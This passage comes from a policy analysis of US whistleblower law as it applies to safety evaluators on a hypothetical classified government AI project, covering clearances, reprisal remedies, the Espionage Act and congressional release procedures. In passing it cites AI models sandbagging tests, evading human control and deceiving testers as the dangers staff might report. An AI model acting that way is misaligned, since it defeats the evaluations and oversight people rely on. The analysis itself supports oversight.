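A larger change would let the inspector general send complaints to Congress and the Director at the same time. The Director could still comment on complaints but could not delay them. This has some precedent. The inspector general must already report to the committees immediately when an investigation focuses on certain senior officials, when he cannot resolve a dispute with the Director over his duties, or when he cannot get important documents.

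Congress could also add a category of urgent concern for catastrophic technical risk. The category might cover evidence that an AI system the government owns, directs or classifies has a dangerous capability that the project's tests are missing, or is evading human control. It should apply in every agency, whether or not the work counts as intelligence, and should expressly include technical disagreements. The inspector general might get a lot of these complaints. To keep the number manageable, Congress could require staff to use the project's dissent procedure first, unless the danger is imminent or the project has missed its deadline to reply.

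After the 2019 whistleblower complaint, a Senate bill proposed, among other changes, giving whistleblowers more latitude to report directly to Congress and widening the definition of "urgent concern," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2021). Congress has since widened the definition, but complaints still go through the Director.

Presidents of both parties would probably object to letting employees take classified concerns to Congress without executive approval. The executive branch has long argued that the Constitution lets the President control classified information, and that Congress cannot authorize his subordinates to disclose it without his approval. The Justice Department used this argument in 1998 to oppose a Senate bill that would have let employees go straight to Congress. When President Clinton signed a weaker law later that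 year, he said that it did not limit his authority to review and control such disclosures.

The argument has some support in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), where the Supreme Court said the President's power over access to secrets comes mainly from his role as commander in chief. But that case concerned one worker's clearance, and the Court acknowledged that Congress might set different rules. Congress can also cite its own constitutional powers, since it funds the project and can hardly oversee work it isn't allowed to know about. The courts have never settled the question for complaints like these, and they probably won't because of the ban on judicial review.

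A compromise would let only the President withhold specific passages of a complaint for national-security reasons. He would have 48 hours to do so and would have to explain the decision to the committees in writing. The committees would still learn immediately that the complaint existed and roughly what it was about. This would not satisfy a President who claims complete control over secrets, but it would make him personally responsible for any refusal.

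In the running case, suppose the NSA runs the project through a contractor. The evaluator could file a written complaint and confirm the same day that she intends to tell Congress. If the inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, the committees should have it within three weeks. If he decided that he could not judge the scores, she would have to wait for security directions from the Director, who has no deadline for giving them and is also responsible for keeping America ahead in AI. The model would probably be finished before the directions arrived. If she were instead a civil servant in the Energy Department, she might be able to show the same scores to a member of Congress that week, provided the NSA had not classified them. In either job, she would have to put her name to a complaint about people who could affect her clearance.

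## Protection from dismissal and loss of clearance

Managers may want to remove an evaluator who signs a complaint. They could dismiss her, transfer her to duller work or ask the agency to withdraw her security clearance. US law forbids all three when they are done as reprisal, which means punishment for a protected disclosure. The law that protects her and the body that enforces it depend on where in government the project is based and who pays her salary.

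### How protection changes with the employer

The table gives the main law for each arrangement. The last row applies to anyone with a clearance, whoever the employer is.

| Where she works | Main law | Who investigates | Can a court hear the case? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency, or Defense Department outside its intelligence agencies, as a civil servant | 5 U.S.C. 2302 | Office of Special Counsel | A federal appeals court, after the Merit Systems Protection Board | Her job back, lost pay, damages |
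| Defense Department contractor | 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Defense Department inspector general | A trial court with a jury, if the department refuses relief or takes more than 210 days | Her job back, lost pay, damages |
| Intelligence agency or its contractor | 50 U.S.C. 3234 | The agency's inspector general | No | Whatever the agency head accepts |
| Energy Department laboratory contractor | 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Energy Department inspector general | A trial court, on the same terms as for defense contractors | Her job back, lost pay, damages |
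| Government corporation | 5 U.S.C. 2302, for disclosures | Office of Special Counsel | As for civil servants | As for civil servants |
| Any of these, if she loses her clearance | 50 U.S.C. 3341(j) | The agency's inspector general | No | Return to her old position as far as practicable, lost pay, up to $300,000 in damages |

Civil servants have the strongest protection. Under their general whistleblower law, the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices*, a dismissal, transfer or performance evaluation can count as reprisal. The Office of Special Counsel can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) to suspend a punishment during an investigation. If the office has not agreed to act within 120 days, the employee can go to the board herself. As under S. 1792, once she shows that her disclosure contributed to the punishment, the agency needs clear and convincing evidence that it would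 have imposed the same punishment without the disclosure.

Contractors' employees get the same rule of proof and can eventually take their case to a jury. Congress created the protection for most civilian contractors as a pilot program in 2013, and Crowell's *Contractor Whistleblower Protections Are Here to Stay* (2017), a law firm note, reports that President Obama signed a law making it permanent. The protection excludes work for the intelligence agencies, so a laboratory employee in New Mexico could take her case to a jury, but an NSA contractor's employee who ran the same tests on the same model could not.

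A separate law, the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, covers intelligence staff. Since 2022 it has protected reports of "mismanagement", whereas the contractor laws require "gross mismanagement". An NSA evaluator would only have to show that she reasonably believed ignoring signs of sandbagging was bad management, not that it was dangerous or illegal. She could also take the report to a member of a congressional intelligence committee, as long as the disclosure was lawful. But while intelligence staff have the widest protection on paper, they have the weakest means of enforcing it, because the law leaves enforcement to the President and gives them no right to sue.

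A government corporation would fall somewhere in between. The general law bars such a corporation from punishing employees for disclosures, but its wording leaves some doubt about whether it also protects employees who refuse an illegal order or help an inspector general. A March 2026 bill would extend protections to employees of government corporations.

### Why the clearance is the weak point

On a classified project, withdrawing a worker's clearance has much the same effect as dismissal, because every job requires one. Every job also required a clearance at the Navy facility in Bremerton, Washington, where Thomas Egan started as a laborer in November 1981. The facility serviced Trident nuclear submarines. The Navy later denied Egan a clearance because of convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, two older convictions that he had left off his application, and past drinking problems.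 It therefore removed him in July 1983.

Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB). In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–3 that the board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance. The board could check only that the Navy had denied it, had followed the required procedures and had no suitable nonsensitive job for him. The Court reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about whether someone might betray secrets, and that doubtful cases should end in denial. It thought that making the Navy prove its case to the board would tip those cases toward granting clearance.

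Egan was not a whistleblower, and nobody accused the Navy of inventing its security concerns. But the ruling also protects an agency that does invent them, because a board barred from reviewing the merits of the agency's reasons cannot easily determine whether they are a pretext.

The effect on contractor employees is worse. The agency, rather than the contractor that employs her, decides whether an evaluator keeps her clearance. If the agency withdraws it, the contractor can truthfully say that it let her go because she could no longer enter the building. A jury might sympathize with her, but that is a strong defense even if the contractor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

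An employee may also have to bring two cases over the same retaliation. The inspectors general's guide *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances* tells employees to report reprisals affecting their clearance to their own agency's inspector general, while most civil servants take other reprisals to the Office of Special Counsel. An evaluator who lost her clearance in March and her job in April would have to explain the same dispute to both offices. The Office of Special Counsel could get her job back but could not restore the clearance she needs to do it.

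Managers can also retaliate less conspicuously by leaving a safety employee's clearance in place and removing her from the access list for her model's compartment, on the ground that she no longer needs to see it. The U.S. Code's ban on retaliatory "access determinations" covers this, since it includes decisions about need-to-know. But retaliation would be hard to prove, because projects move people between compartments all the time, and a manager who has just given her tests to somebody else can correctly say that she no longer needs the results.

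### The review inside the executive branch

*Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* (Aftergood, 2012) reports that President Obama acted alone because Congress had repeatedly failed to extend the general whistleblower law to intelligence staff. His Presidential Policy Directive 19, *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (White House, 2012), forbade reprisals against intelligence employees and forbade any agency to punish a protected disclosure by acting against someone's security clearance. Congress put both bans into law in 2014 and extended them to contractors' employees.

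The U.S. Code now sets out most of the review that follows the loss of a clearance:

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending access during an investigation | Agency | One year without any appeal, or longer if the agency head certifies that this would prevent imminent harm |
| Appealing a decision | Employee | 90 days from notice |
| Establishing the facts | Inspector general | 180 days, with extensions |
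| Deciding whether the disclosure contributed | Agency | No limit |
| Appealing to the Director of National Intelligence | Employee | 60 days from notice of the final decision |
| Convening an external panel at the employee's request | Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who may refuse | No limit |
| Reviewing the claim | Panel of three inspectors general | 270 days |
| Responding to the panel | Agency head | 90 days |

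She can ask for a panel without first appealing to the Director. If she filed everything on the first possible day and everyone else took the full time allowed, the steps with time limits would last 905 days, or about two and a half years. The steps without time limits would add to that.

The first step, suspension, does the most damage because it requires only an investigation, not proof, and a safety employee cannot challenge it for a year. A manager who wanted her out of the way while a model finished training would not need the second step.

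The agency then judges her claim under rules that favor the agency. As in a civil-service case, she has to show that her disclosure contributed to the decision. But the agency only has to show that it would probably have made the same decision anyway, rather than prove this by clear and convincing evidence. The reviewer must also give "utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the security threat. If an official writes that an evaluator's habit of keeping private notes endangers the model's weights, it is hard to see how she could rebut him under that standard.

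A safety employee's appeal beyond the agency goes to the Director of National Intelligence, who also leads the government's AI task force. She can instead turn to an external panel, which is more independent. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community normally chairs the panel and picks two other inspectors general to join it. The U.S. Code bars the inspector general of the agency that made the decision from serving. The panel can only recommend that the agency head take corrective action. The agency head must give the recommendation "full consideration" and report what he did. If he doesn't report, the Director tells the President.

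The employee has little recourse after that. Under its own terms, the directive created no right enforceable in court, and the later clearance law was written to avoid permitting judicial review. In *Where We Stand on President Obama's "Policy Directive" on National Security Whistleblowers*, an article for an advocacy group, Orr complains that agencies have sole authority over cases about their own retaliation. This slightly overstates the problem, because the panel comes from outside the agency, but the agency does make the final decision.

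An agency can also avoid the whole procedure. Neither ban applies if the agency simultaneously dismisses the employee under certain national-security powers and tells the congressional intelligence committees within 30 days. These powers are meant for emergencies, and using one on a known whistleblower would attract attention in Congress. But an agency head who is angry with an employee might call them a threat and use the exception to dismiss them.

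A government-run AI project could close one gap in these rules without waiting for Congress. The clearance law protects disclosures to supervisors in the employee's own chain of command, supervisors responsible for the subject, inspectors general and any staff the agency head designates to receive them. A dissent panel or the duty officer who halts training might not fall into any of these groups. The agency head could designate them in a one-page memo, and should do so before the project begins. Otherwise the law might not protect an evaluator who followed the project's own dissent procedure.

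### How the protections have performed

In 2018, the Daily Beast described an unfinished review by the intelligence community inspector general's office of 190 reprisal complaints at six agencies. The agencies had found in the employee's favor in one case, which took 742 days.

One in 190 is about half a percent. Many of the other 189 complaints were probably weak, since people who lose a promotion often blame something they once said, but it is hard to believe that all of them were wrong. Those complaints came before Congress strengthened the rules in 2022. Still, an employee who heard this figure would reasonably conclude that she shouldn't rely on the procedure.

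In 2020, GAO looked at six intelligence inspectors general, who had received 5,794 complaints of every kind in two years and opened 960 investigations. The average completed investigation took between 113 and 410 days, depending on the office. Those figures aren't specific to reprisal and don't measure how often employees win, but they suggest that an evaluator should expect to wait months for an answer, even in the faster offices.

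The Energy Department has a poor record of punishing contractors for retaliation, though it had the power to do so. GAO reported in 2016 that the department had issued only two violation notices for retaliation in the previous 20 years. The low number probably doesn't mean retaliation was rare, given the history of the laboratories and cleanup sites.

Walter Tamosaitis worked at one of those sites, the Hanford nuclear reservation in Washington State, where contractors were building a plant to treat radioactive waste. He was a senior engineer for URS, a subcontractor to Bechtel, and he argued that the plant's design had unsolved technical problems. URS removed him from the project in July 2010 and said Bechtel had asked it to.

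Tamosaitis complained to the Labor Department under a law that protects nuclear workers, and sued after a year passed without a decision. A trial judge ruled against him. In *Tamosaitis v. URS* (2014), a federal appeals court revived his claim against his employer and held that he was entitled to a jury trial. It held that URS could not escape liability by carrying out Bechtel's wishes. But the court upheld the ruling for the Energy Department, because he had not had a complaint pending against it for the required year before suing.

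It took Tamosaitis about four years after his removal to win the right to a trial. Money can compensate an engineer, but it comes far too late to affect the design he objected to. The ruling is also about as favorable as an AI evaluator could hope for, because Tamosaitis's claim did not depend on a clearance and concerned nuclear safety, for which Congress has written a special law. An AI evaluator would have to rely on the general contractor law, and might have to explain to a jury why her employer should have kept her on after she lost her access.

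### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, President Trump dismissed officials at both of the bodies that protect civil servants: Hampton Dellinger, the head of the Office of Special Counsel, and Cathy Harris, a member of the MSPB. Both sued and briefly got their jobs back before higher courts let the dismissals take effect. The MSPB then lacked a quorum for about half the year, until a new member arrived in October. Its judges could still hear cases, but the board could not rule on appeals from their decisions, so a civil servant could win her case and still have to wait for the agency's appeal to be decided.

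In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management also finalized a rule that lets the President move career officials whose work influences policy into a new category. It expected the category to cover about 50,000 positions. Officials in it cannot appeal a dismissal to the MSPB, and their own agencies handle their whistleblower complaints instead of the Office of Special Counsel. Supporters argue that an elected President should be able to remove officials who obstruct his policies. That argument is reasonable for officials who draft regulations but much weaker for staff who run tests.

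Safety staff may or may not count as policymakers, depending on their duties. An evaluator who only measures what a model can do is not making policy, but a colleague who drafts the danger thresholds or advises the board on whether to continue training arguably is. The distinction also matters in intelligence agencies, because the U.S. Code's ban on reprisals against their employees excludes policymaking positions. The ban protecting contractors' employees has no such exclusion, and neither does the separate ban on retaliating through security clearances. The order that creates an AI project should state that its safety posts are technical, so that nobody can reclassify an employee as a policymaker after she raises concerns.

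Another March 2026 bill concerns people whose job is to report problems. Under the general law, a civil servant whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing has to prove that a manager actually acted in reprisal for a report she made in the normal course of her work. Other employees start by showing only that their disclosure contributed to the action against them. The extra requirement exists because an auditor who files critical reports every week could otherwise attribute any bad performance review to one of them.

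The hurdle may not apply to an AI evaluator, since a model that fails a safety test has not committed "wrongdoing" in the usual sense. An agency's lawyers could argue that it does, and litigating that question alone would add months to a case. Congress removed a similar hurdle from the clearance law in 2022, so the U.S. Code already protects people from losing their access for reports they make in the normal course of duty. Extending the same rule to dismissals would be a small change, and safety staff would benefit more than almost anyone.

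Contractors' employees came closer to getting a new law. The Senate's version of the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2026) is dated April 29, 2026. On May 21, the Senate passed a second bill with the same purpose, S. 4631, by unanimous consent. The text in the Congressional Record's *Senate Floor* (2026) would protect employees who refuse an order to break a law related to their contract. It would also establish that no executive branch official has the authority to ask a contractor to retaliate. If an official did so, the head of the agency could propose discipline after an inspector general's investigation.

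That last provision addresses a weakness in the present law for intelligence contractors. The law forbids reprisals even when an agency official requests them, unless the request is a "nondiscretionary directive" within the official's authority. An NSA official could therefore protect a contractor from blame by ordering it to remove an evaluator and leaving it no choice.

S. 4631 would also repeal the exclusion of intelligence work from the general contractor laws. The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, on July 20, but that bill leaves the exclusion in place (Congressional Record, 2026). FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* correctly reports that the House bill omits intelligence contractors, while National Whistleblower Center's *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026) claims that both bills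 end the exclusion. For a classified AI project, this may be the most important difference between the bills.

The Senate put the House bill on its calendar the next day, according to U.S. Congress' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026). Like S. 1792, both versions will lapse in January unless the two chambers agree on one text first. Neither version would change who reviews a clearance. An official who suspends an evaluator's access has not asked her employer to do anything, but the employer will usually conclude that it should dismiss her.

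Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals have a similar limit. She suggests bringing dissent channels under the whistleblower law and widening the contractor law's "substantial and specific danger" test to cover a reasonable belief that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Both are good ideas, particularly the second, since an evaluator can seldom show that a catastrophe is near. But they would only protect more reports, and a project can still suspend the clearance of someone whose report the law fully protects.

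### Who should have the last word on a clearance

Whistleblower advocates sometimes understate the case for leaving clearances to the executive. In its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (1987) in the Egan case, the Justice Department pointed out that the MSPB's job is to protect employees, not national security. Wrongly restoring a clearance can also do more harm than wrongly suspending one. An agency that suspends an honest evaluator harms one person and loses the project a tester, but a spy whose clearance is restored by a board may copy the model's weights, and no later ruling can get them back.

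However, that argument concerns whether someone can be trusted with secrets, while a reprisal case concerns why an official acted when he did. Courts routinely decide questions of motive, and they can sometimes do so without judging the clearance decision. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), a federal appeals court allowed an FBI employee to pursue a claim that colleagues had reported him as a security risk for discriminatory or retaliatory reasons, but only if they had knowingly given false information. The court would not second-guess the security officials who acted on the report.

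Congress probably has room to act on this distinction. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, Fisher (2009) argues that lower courts have misread the case as a broad constitutional ruling, when the Court was deciding what Congress had intended in a civil-service statute. On his reading, how far the President's authority extends depends partly on what Congress enacts. Presidents would dispute that. A law ordering an agency to give a particular person access to secrets would also be legally much weaker than one ordering it to pay her.

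Interim reinstatement is the least attractive remedy in a clearance case. Restoring a suspended evaluator's compartmented access during the investigation would be reckless if the suspicion were genuine, and nobody can yet know whether it is. A project could instead give her unclassified work. The Navy had no such job for Egan, but an AI project could easily create one, such as studying sandbagging in public models. This is one reason to keep a small unclassified research group.

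Keeping her on full pay is much easier to defend. The Navy paid Egan until it removed him, although he was not challenging a reprisal. The clearance law already requires the government to let people keep their "government employment status" during an appeal "to the extent practicable", but this does not guarantee a salary and offers little to a contractor's employee. The project's contract should require the contractor to keep paying her and the agency to reimburse the contractor.

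If a suspended employee earns $300,000 a year and the review takes the full 905 days, her pay would total about $744,000, roughly what the hypothetical training cluster costs every three hours. Some people would abuse the arrangement by filing a complaint whenever they came under investigation. To prevent this, the inspector general could take two weeks to check that the employee made a protected disclosure before the suspension and that her claim is not frivolous. A few people would still get long paid leave they didn't deserve, which seems tolerable.

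Giving the outside panel binding power would help most in the long run, if Congress limited that power to the question of motive. Congress could build on the existing panel. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community would have to convene it whenever a claim passed the initial check, and the panel, rather than the agency, would decide whether the clearance decision was a reprisal. If it was, the panel could order pay and damages without a cap and require officials uninvolved in the dispute to reconsider the employee's clearance. The agency would still judge who is trustworthy. Only the President could overrule the panel, in writing, with a copy to the intelligence committees.

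This panel would be imperfect because the President can dismiss inspectors general, as he did on a large scale in 2025, and three of them may be too sympathetic to the agencies they work with. A retired judge with a clearance would be a useful fourth member, or could replace one of the three.

None of these remedies ensures that anyone examines the evidence while it still matters. Taking away an evaluator's access removes the person who best understands the objection, and a tired review panel could easily let the case drop. The project should therefore continue any dissent or halt request she filed before her suspension, with a cleared surrogate arguing it from her records. This rule would require almost no additional resources, and it would weaken the motive for reprisal because suspending her would no longer stop the objection.

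In the running case, suppose the NSA runs the project through a contractor, and the evaluator has just told the inspector general that she intends to go to Congress. Her manager truthfully reports that she saved notes about the test design in the wrong folder, as half the team has done. The NSA suspends her access while it investigates, and the contractor, which has no unclassified work, lays her off. She can ask the inspector general to examine the layoff, but she must wait a year to appeal the suspension and cannot take either decision to a jury. The Senate's contractor bill would let her take the layoff to a jury, but the contractor would argue that she had no access. If she worked for a contractor at an Energy Department laboratory, she could already sue over the layoff, but she would face the same argument. Guaranteed pay would at least preserve her income, and a surrogate would still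 be asking about the scores when the model reached its next checkpoint.

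## Going public when the cleared routes fail

If the surrogate loses the argument, the inspector general can't judge the scores, and the Director's security directions never arrive, the evaluator may have nobody left to whom she can lawfully show her results. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* addresses private employees in this position in its fourth principle, on going public as a last resort. It adds that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

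### Trade secrets and state secrets

The letter's fourth principle leaves employees free to go to the public unless they have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. A classified American project would not meet that condition, because a complaint meant for Congress includes the employee's name and the inspector general who receives it may know nothing about AI. Taken literally, the principle would therefore let almost anyone on the project go public. No government would agree to that, and a government would be right to refuse when the secrets include things like model weights.

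In companies, the principle would fill a gap in the law. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but LawAI explains that the sole purpose must be to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who tells a newspaper about a dangerous but legal model has no such immunity, so a promise from her employer not to retaliate is worth having. In government, only the President could promise anything comparable, because he can declassify the information or pardon the person who disclosed it.

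Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), information stays classified even after someone leaks it. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) still cites that order for the classification levels. If a newspaper published an evaluator's results, outside researchers could argue about them freely, but the colleagues who knew whether the results were right would have to keep quiet.

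### Secrecy agreements and prepublication review

Everyone with a clearance signs a lifelong nondisclosure agreement. By law, the agreement must state that it does not override the right to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. People admitted to intelligence compartments sign a second agreement that requires them to submit anything they write about that work to the agency before showing it to an uncleared person. This process is called prepublication review, and the agency has up to 30 working days to reply.

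Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the agency's activities in South Vietnam without first submitting it to the CIA for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), six U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled against him anyway, because he had promised to let the CIA check for such information before he published. They awarded the government all his profits, including about $60,000 in advances. Three dissenters objected that no statute or contract authorized this remedy.

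The majority reasoned that an author who relies on his own judgment may reveal something that the CIA, with its "broader understanding of what may expose classified information", would have recognized as harmful. This argument is serious in AI too, because a harmless-looking sentence about how a test works could reveal to a rival what the model had trained on. But a project could make the same argument against almost any sentence, and an author without access to all the relevant information has no way to rebut it.

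In principle, prepublication review should clear an opinion that reveals nothing classified. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that if the CIA and an author could not agree on a submitted manuscript, the CIA would have to seek an injunction to block publication. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld the system against five former officials who had complained of vague standards and long delays.

In 2020, a career official reviewed a memoir by John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, and concluded that it no longer contained classified information. A political appointee then began a second review and disagreed, and Bolton published without final approval. A judge refused to block the book, which was already in warehouses and newsrooms, but thought that Bolton had probably disclosed secrets and endangered national security. The second review may therefore have been justified,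 but an evaluator who criticized a project the White House cared about would have reason to fear the same treatment.

### What the Espionage Act punishes

No single statute makes every disclosure of classified information a crime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017). The main statute, the Espionage Act of 1917, predates the modern classification system and instead protects "national defense information." The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal Cases Involving Unauthorized Disclosures to the News Media* (2019) notes that classified information doesn't automatically qualify, though its classification is often relevant. Prosecutors must show a jury that the disclosure was at least potentially damaging to the United States or useful to a foreign government. Each count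 can bring up to ten years in prison.

A model's ability to write cyberattacks would probably qualify as national defense information, but it is much less clear whether a manager's refusal to investigate a strange test score would. An employee who disclosed the refusal would find out only at her trial.

Thoelecke (2026) explains in *The Public Interest Defense* that the Espionage Act treats motive as irrelevant and so makes little distinction between a spy and a whistleblower. The Congressional Research Service found in a later edition of its report that no court had acquitted anyone on the ground that the public interest justified an otherwise unlawful leak. The government has never prosecuted a traditional news organization for publishing leaked secrets, so the legal risk falls almost entirely on the employee who leaks them.

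Whistleblower law may protect some civil servants who disclose unclassified information to the press. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that his agency was withdrawing marshals from overnight flights to save money. The agency later dismissed him for revealing sensitive security information. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the whistleblower law could protect him because a regulation, not a statute, had forbidden the disclosure. The law excludes disclosures that a statute prohibits. It also excludes information that an executive order requires officials to keep secret, so protection depends largely on what the project classifies. The law does not cover intelligence staff, and the laws for contractors' employees do not list journalists among the people who may receive their reports.

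### Challenging the classification itself

An employee who thinks that managers have classified a document to avoid embarrassment can formally challenge the classification. Under the 2009 order, people with authorized access are encouraged and expected to challenge improper classification. Agencies must have an impartial official or panel review the challenge, may not punish the challenger, and must tell her that she can appeal to an interagency panel. Under the implementing rules, the agency has 60 days to give an initial response, and she can go to the appeals panel if she has received no response after 120 days.

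Such a challenge would seldom get the results of a dangerous-capability test declassified, because the order allows officials to classify the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems related to national security. A challenge to part of a document could have a better chance. The order requires the agency to mark which portions are classified and which are not, and officials should not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so. A paragraph recording that a manager had rejected a dissent without ordering further tests reveals nothing about how to build a model. However, officials can classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something damaging.

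The order allows the release of properly classified information in "exceptional cases" where the public interest outweighs the need for secrecy. The agency head or a senior agency official decides, and the provision creates no right that a court could enforce. In a government-run AI project, the person deciding could be the one whose judgment the release would call into question.

### Thomas Drake and Edward Snowden

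Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, used official channels first. He believed the agency was wasting money on a surveillance program called Trailblazer and neglecting a cheaper system with better privacy protections. He raised this with his superiors, the NSA's inspector general and congressional staff, and he helped the Defense Department's inspector general investigate a complaint by others. In 2004 that office produced a secret report that largely supported the complaint. The NSA later abandoned Trailblazer after spending more than $1 billion.

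Drake then began talking to a reporter at the *Baltimore Sun*, and says he gave her only unclassified information. Prosecutors indicted him in 2010 for keeping secret documents at home, obstructing justice and lying to investigators. J. William Leonard, who had run the office that oversees classification, formally complained that one of the documents should never have been secret. In 2011, after Drake had lost his career, prosecutors dropped the original charges and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a computer.

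Edward Snowden, a contractor's employee at the NSA, gave journalists a huge collection of secret documents in 2013. He says he first raised his concerns with colleagues. The NSA says it found only one relevant email, in which he asked about legal authorities. Snowden has cited Drake's treatment as a reason for going outside official channels. He also had less protection than government staff, because President Obama's 2012 directive did not stop contractors from dismissing their employees. He has lived in Russia since 2013 and faces charges under the Espionage Act.

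Official reviews of Snowden's disclosures reached very different conclusions, partly because they addressed different questions. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee concluded that he had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy, and had done tremendous damage to national security. Much of the committee's evidence is classified, and journalists who worked with Snowden dispute parts of its account.

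The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined one program Edward Snowden had revealed, the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. In January 2014 a majority of its members found that the program had no adequate legal basis. The board could not identify any terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. A federal appeals court ruled the collection unlawful in 2015, and Congress voted to end it a few weeks later.

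The committee and the board may both have been right. Revealing the telephone program led to a reform that secret oversight had failed to produce, but that reform can't justify releasing documents about unrelated military and intelligence work. A sensible law would treat the two kinds of disclosure differently, but the Espionage Act would not let Snowden argue that the public benefited from either.

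### Who should decide what the public learns

A mistaken disclosure is probably more dangerous in AI than in most secret work. Even without the model weights, a training algorithm that fits on one page may save a rival months of research. Disclosing a newly discovered software vulnerability helps criminals until someone fixes it. A project also can't take back an algorithm once it is on the internet, though it can end a mistaken halt within the hour.

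A large staff makes such mistakes more likely. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever most overestimates the benefit. Suppose each of 500 employees has a 1 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish a secret. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will publish it is more than 99 percent. With ten employees, it is just under 10 percent. Real colleagues influence each other, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why even a project full of conscientious people could not let each of them decide alone.

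Exposure may make officials use the cleared routes properly, because a manager who expects a dissent to stay secret loses little by ignoring it. In 2019 the Trump administration gave Congress the whistleblower complaint about Ukraine only under political pressure. That pressure began to build once the committees knew the complaint existed, and press reports about its contents soon added to it. OpenAI likewise withdrew its exit agreements after the press reported on them.

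The public also has a claim to be told that it lacks in most disputes about secrecy, because silence about a model that may be evading its tests could leave people exposed to a danger they have had no chance to accept or refuse. Keeping a submarine's position secret, by contrast, protects the crew and the country from the same enemy.

Neither argument settles whether a particular piece of information should be kept secret. The case for secrecy is overwhelming for weights, algorithms and unrepaired vulnerabilities, but quite weak for the fact that a project has missed a deadline to answer its own safety staff. Most of the information the public needs to hold a project to account is like the missed deadline, so it is worth looking for legal ways to release it.

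### Public counts and unclassified summaries

The least intrusive option is for the project to report each quarter how many dissents its staff filed, how many it answered on time, how many were still unresolved when training moved to the next stage, and how often managers restarted a run over the objection of the person who halted it. The cleared external reviewers should do the counting, since managers could shrink the total by recording dissents as "questions".

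Intelligence agencies already publish similar figures. After Snowden's disclosures, Congress required annual statistics on the use of several surveillance powers. A rival could learn from a rising count that an AI project was having trouble, but it would not learn how to fix its own model. Small numbers could identify people, so the project should report totals across all its models and publish them after a delay. The main weakness of a count is that it doesn't distinguish trivial disputes from grave ones. Three unresolved dissents might concern the wording of a form or a model that is deceiving its testers.

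A short written summary would be more informative. Congress set a useful precedent in 2015 by requiring officials to review the secret surveillance court's significant opinions for release. If an opinion has to stay secret, officials can instead publish an unclassified summary of its legal interpretation. Under the 2009 classification order, officials are already supposed to put secrets in a classified addendum "whenever practicable" if the secrets make up only a small part of a document, but officials judge what is practicable.

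An AI project could require a public summary of every dissent that is unresolved at a checkpoint. The dissenter would write a paragraph without technical details, and her manager could add another. A classification officer would then have, say, ten working days to identify the exact words that must be removed and explain why, and an outside reviewer would settle any dispute. This would require the person who wants secrecy to justify it. Some of the paragraphs would be bland. In a small compartment, colleagues would also easily guess who had written them, so the dissenter should be able to refuse publication.

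### Release by Congress

The Senate Intelligence Committee has a procedure for publishing secrets against the President's wishes. Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, which created the committee in 1976, lets the committee disclose information if it decides that doing so would serve the public interest. The table shows the procedure for classified information that the executive branch supplied and wants to keep secret, following the text in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*.

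| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on disclosure | Committee | 5 days from any member's request |
| Consulting the two party leaders | Committee | No limit |
| Objecting personally and in writing | President | 5 days from notice |
| Referring the dispute to the full Senate | Both party leaders together, or a majority of the committee | No limit |
| Reporting the matter to the Senate | Committee chairman | First day in session after the committee votes to refer it |
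| Opening a closed session | Senate | Fourth day in session after the report, unless the leaders agree on an earlier time |
| Voting in public, without debate | Senate | Normally by the ninth day in session after the report |

If nobody stalled, the process could take about a month, which is quick for a classified complaint. But Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate's Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014) reports that the full Senate had apparently never voted on a release under section 8, perhaps partly because the procedure is so elaborate. The Star Tribune noted in 2013 that some committee members had often said they wanted to warn the public about the telephone program but its secrecy prevented them, even though the resolution gave them a way to try.

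In April 2014 the committee took a more cooperative route with its report on the CIA's interrogation program, voting to send the summary to the executive branch for declassification. It published the summary in December, after months of argument over what to black out.

The House Intelligence Committee has a similar rule. Point of Order's *The HPSCI Russia Report, Reconsidered* describes how the committee used it on January 29, 2018, when it voted to release a memo by its Republican chairman, Devin Nunes, criticizing the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. The President did not object, but when the committee voted to release the Democrats' reply, he asked for changes first. A majority can therefore use such a rule selectively, with the help of a friendly President.

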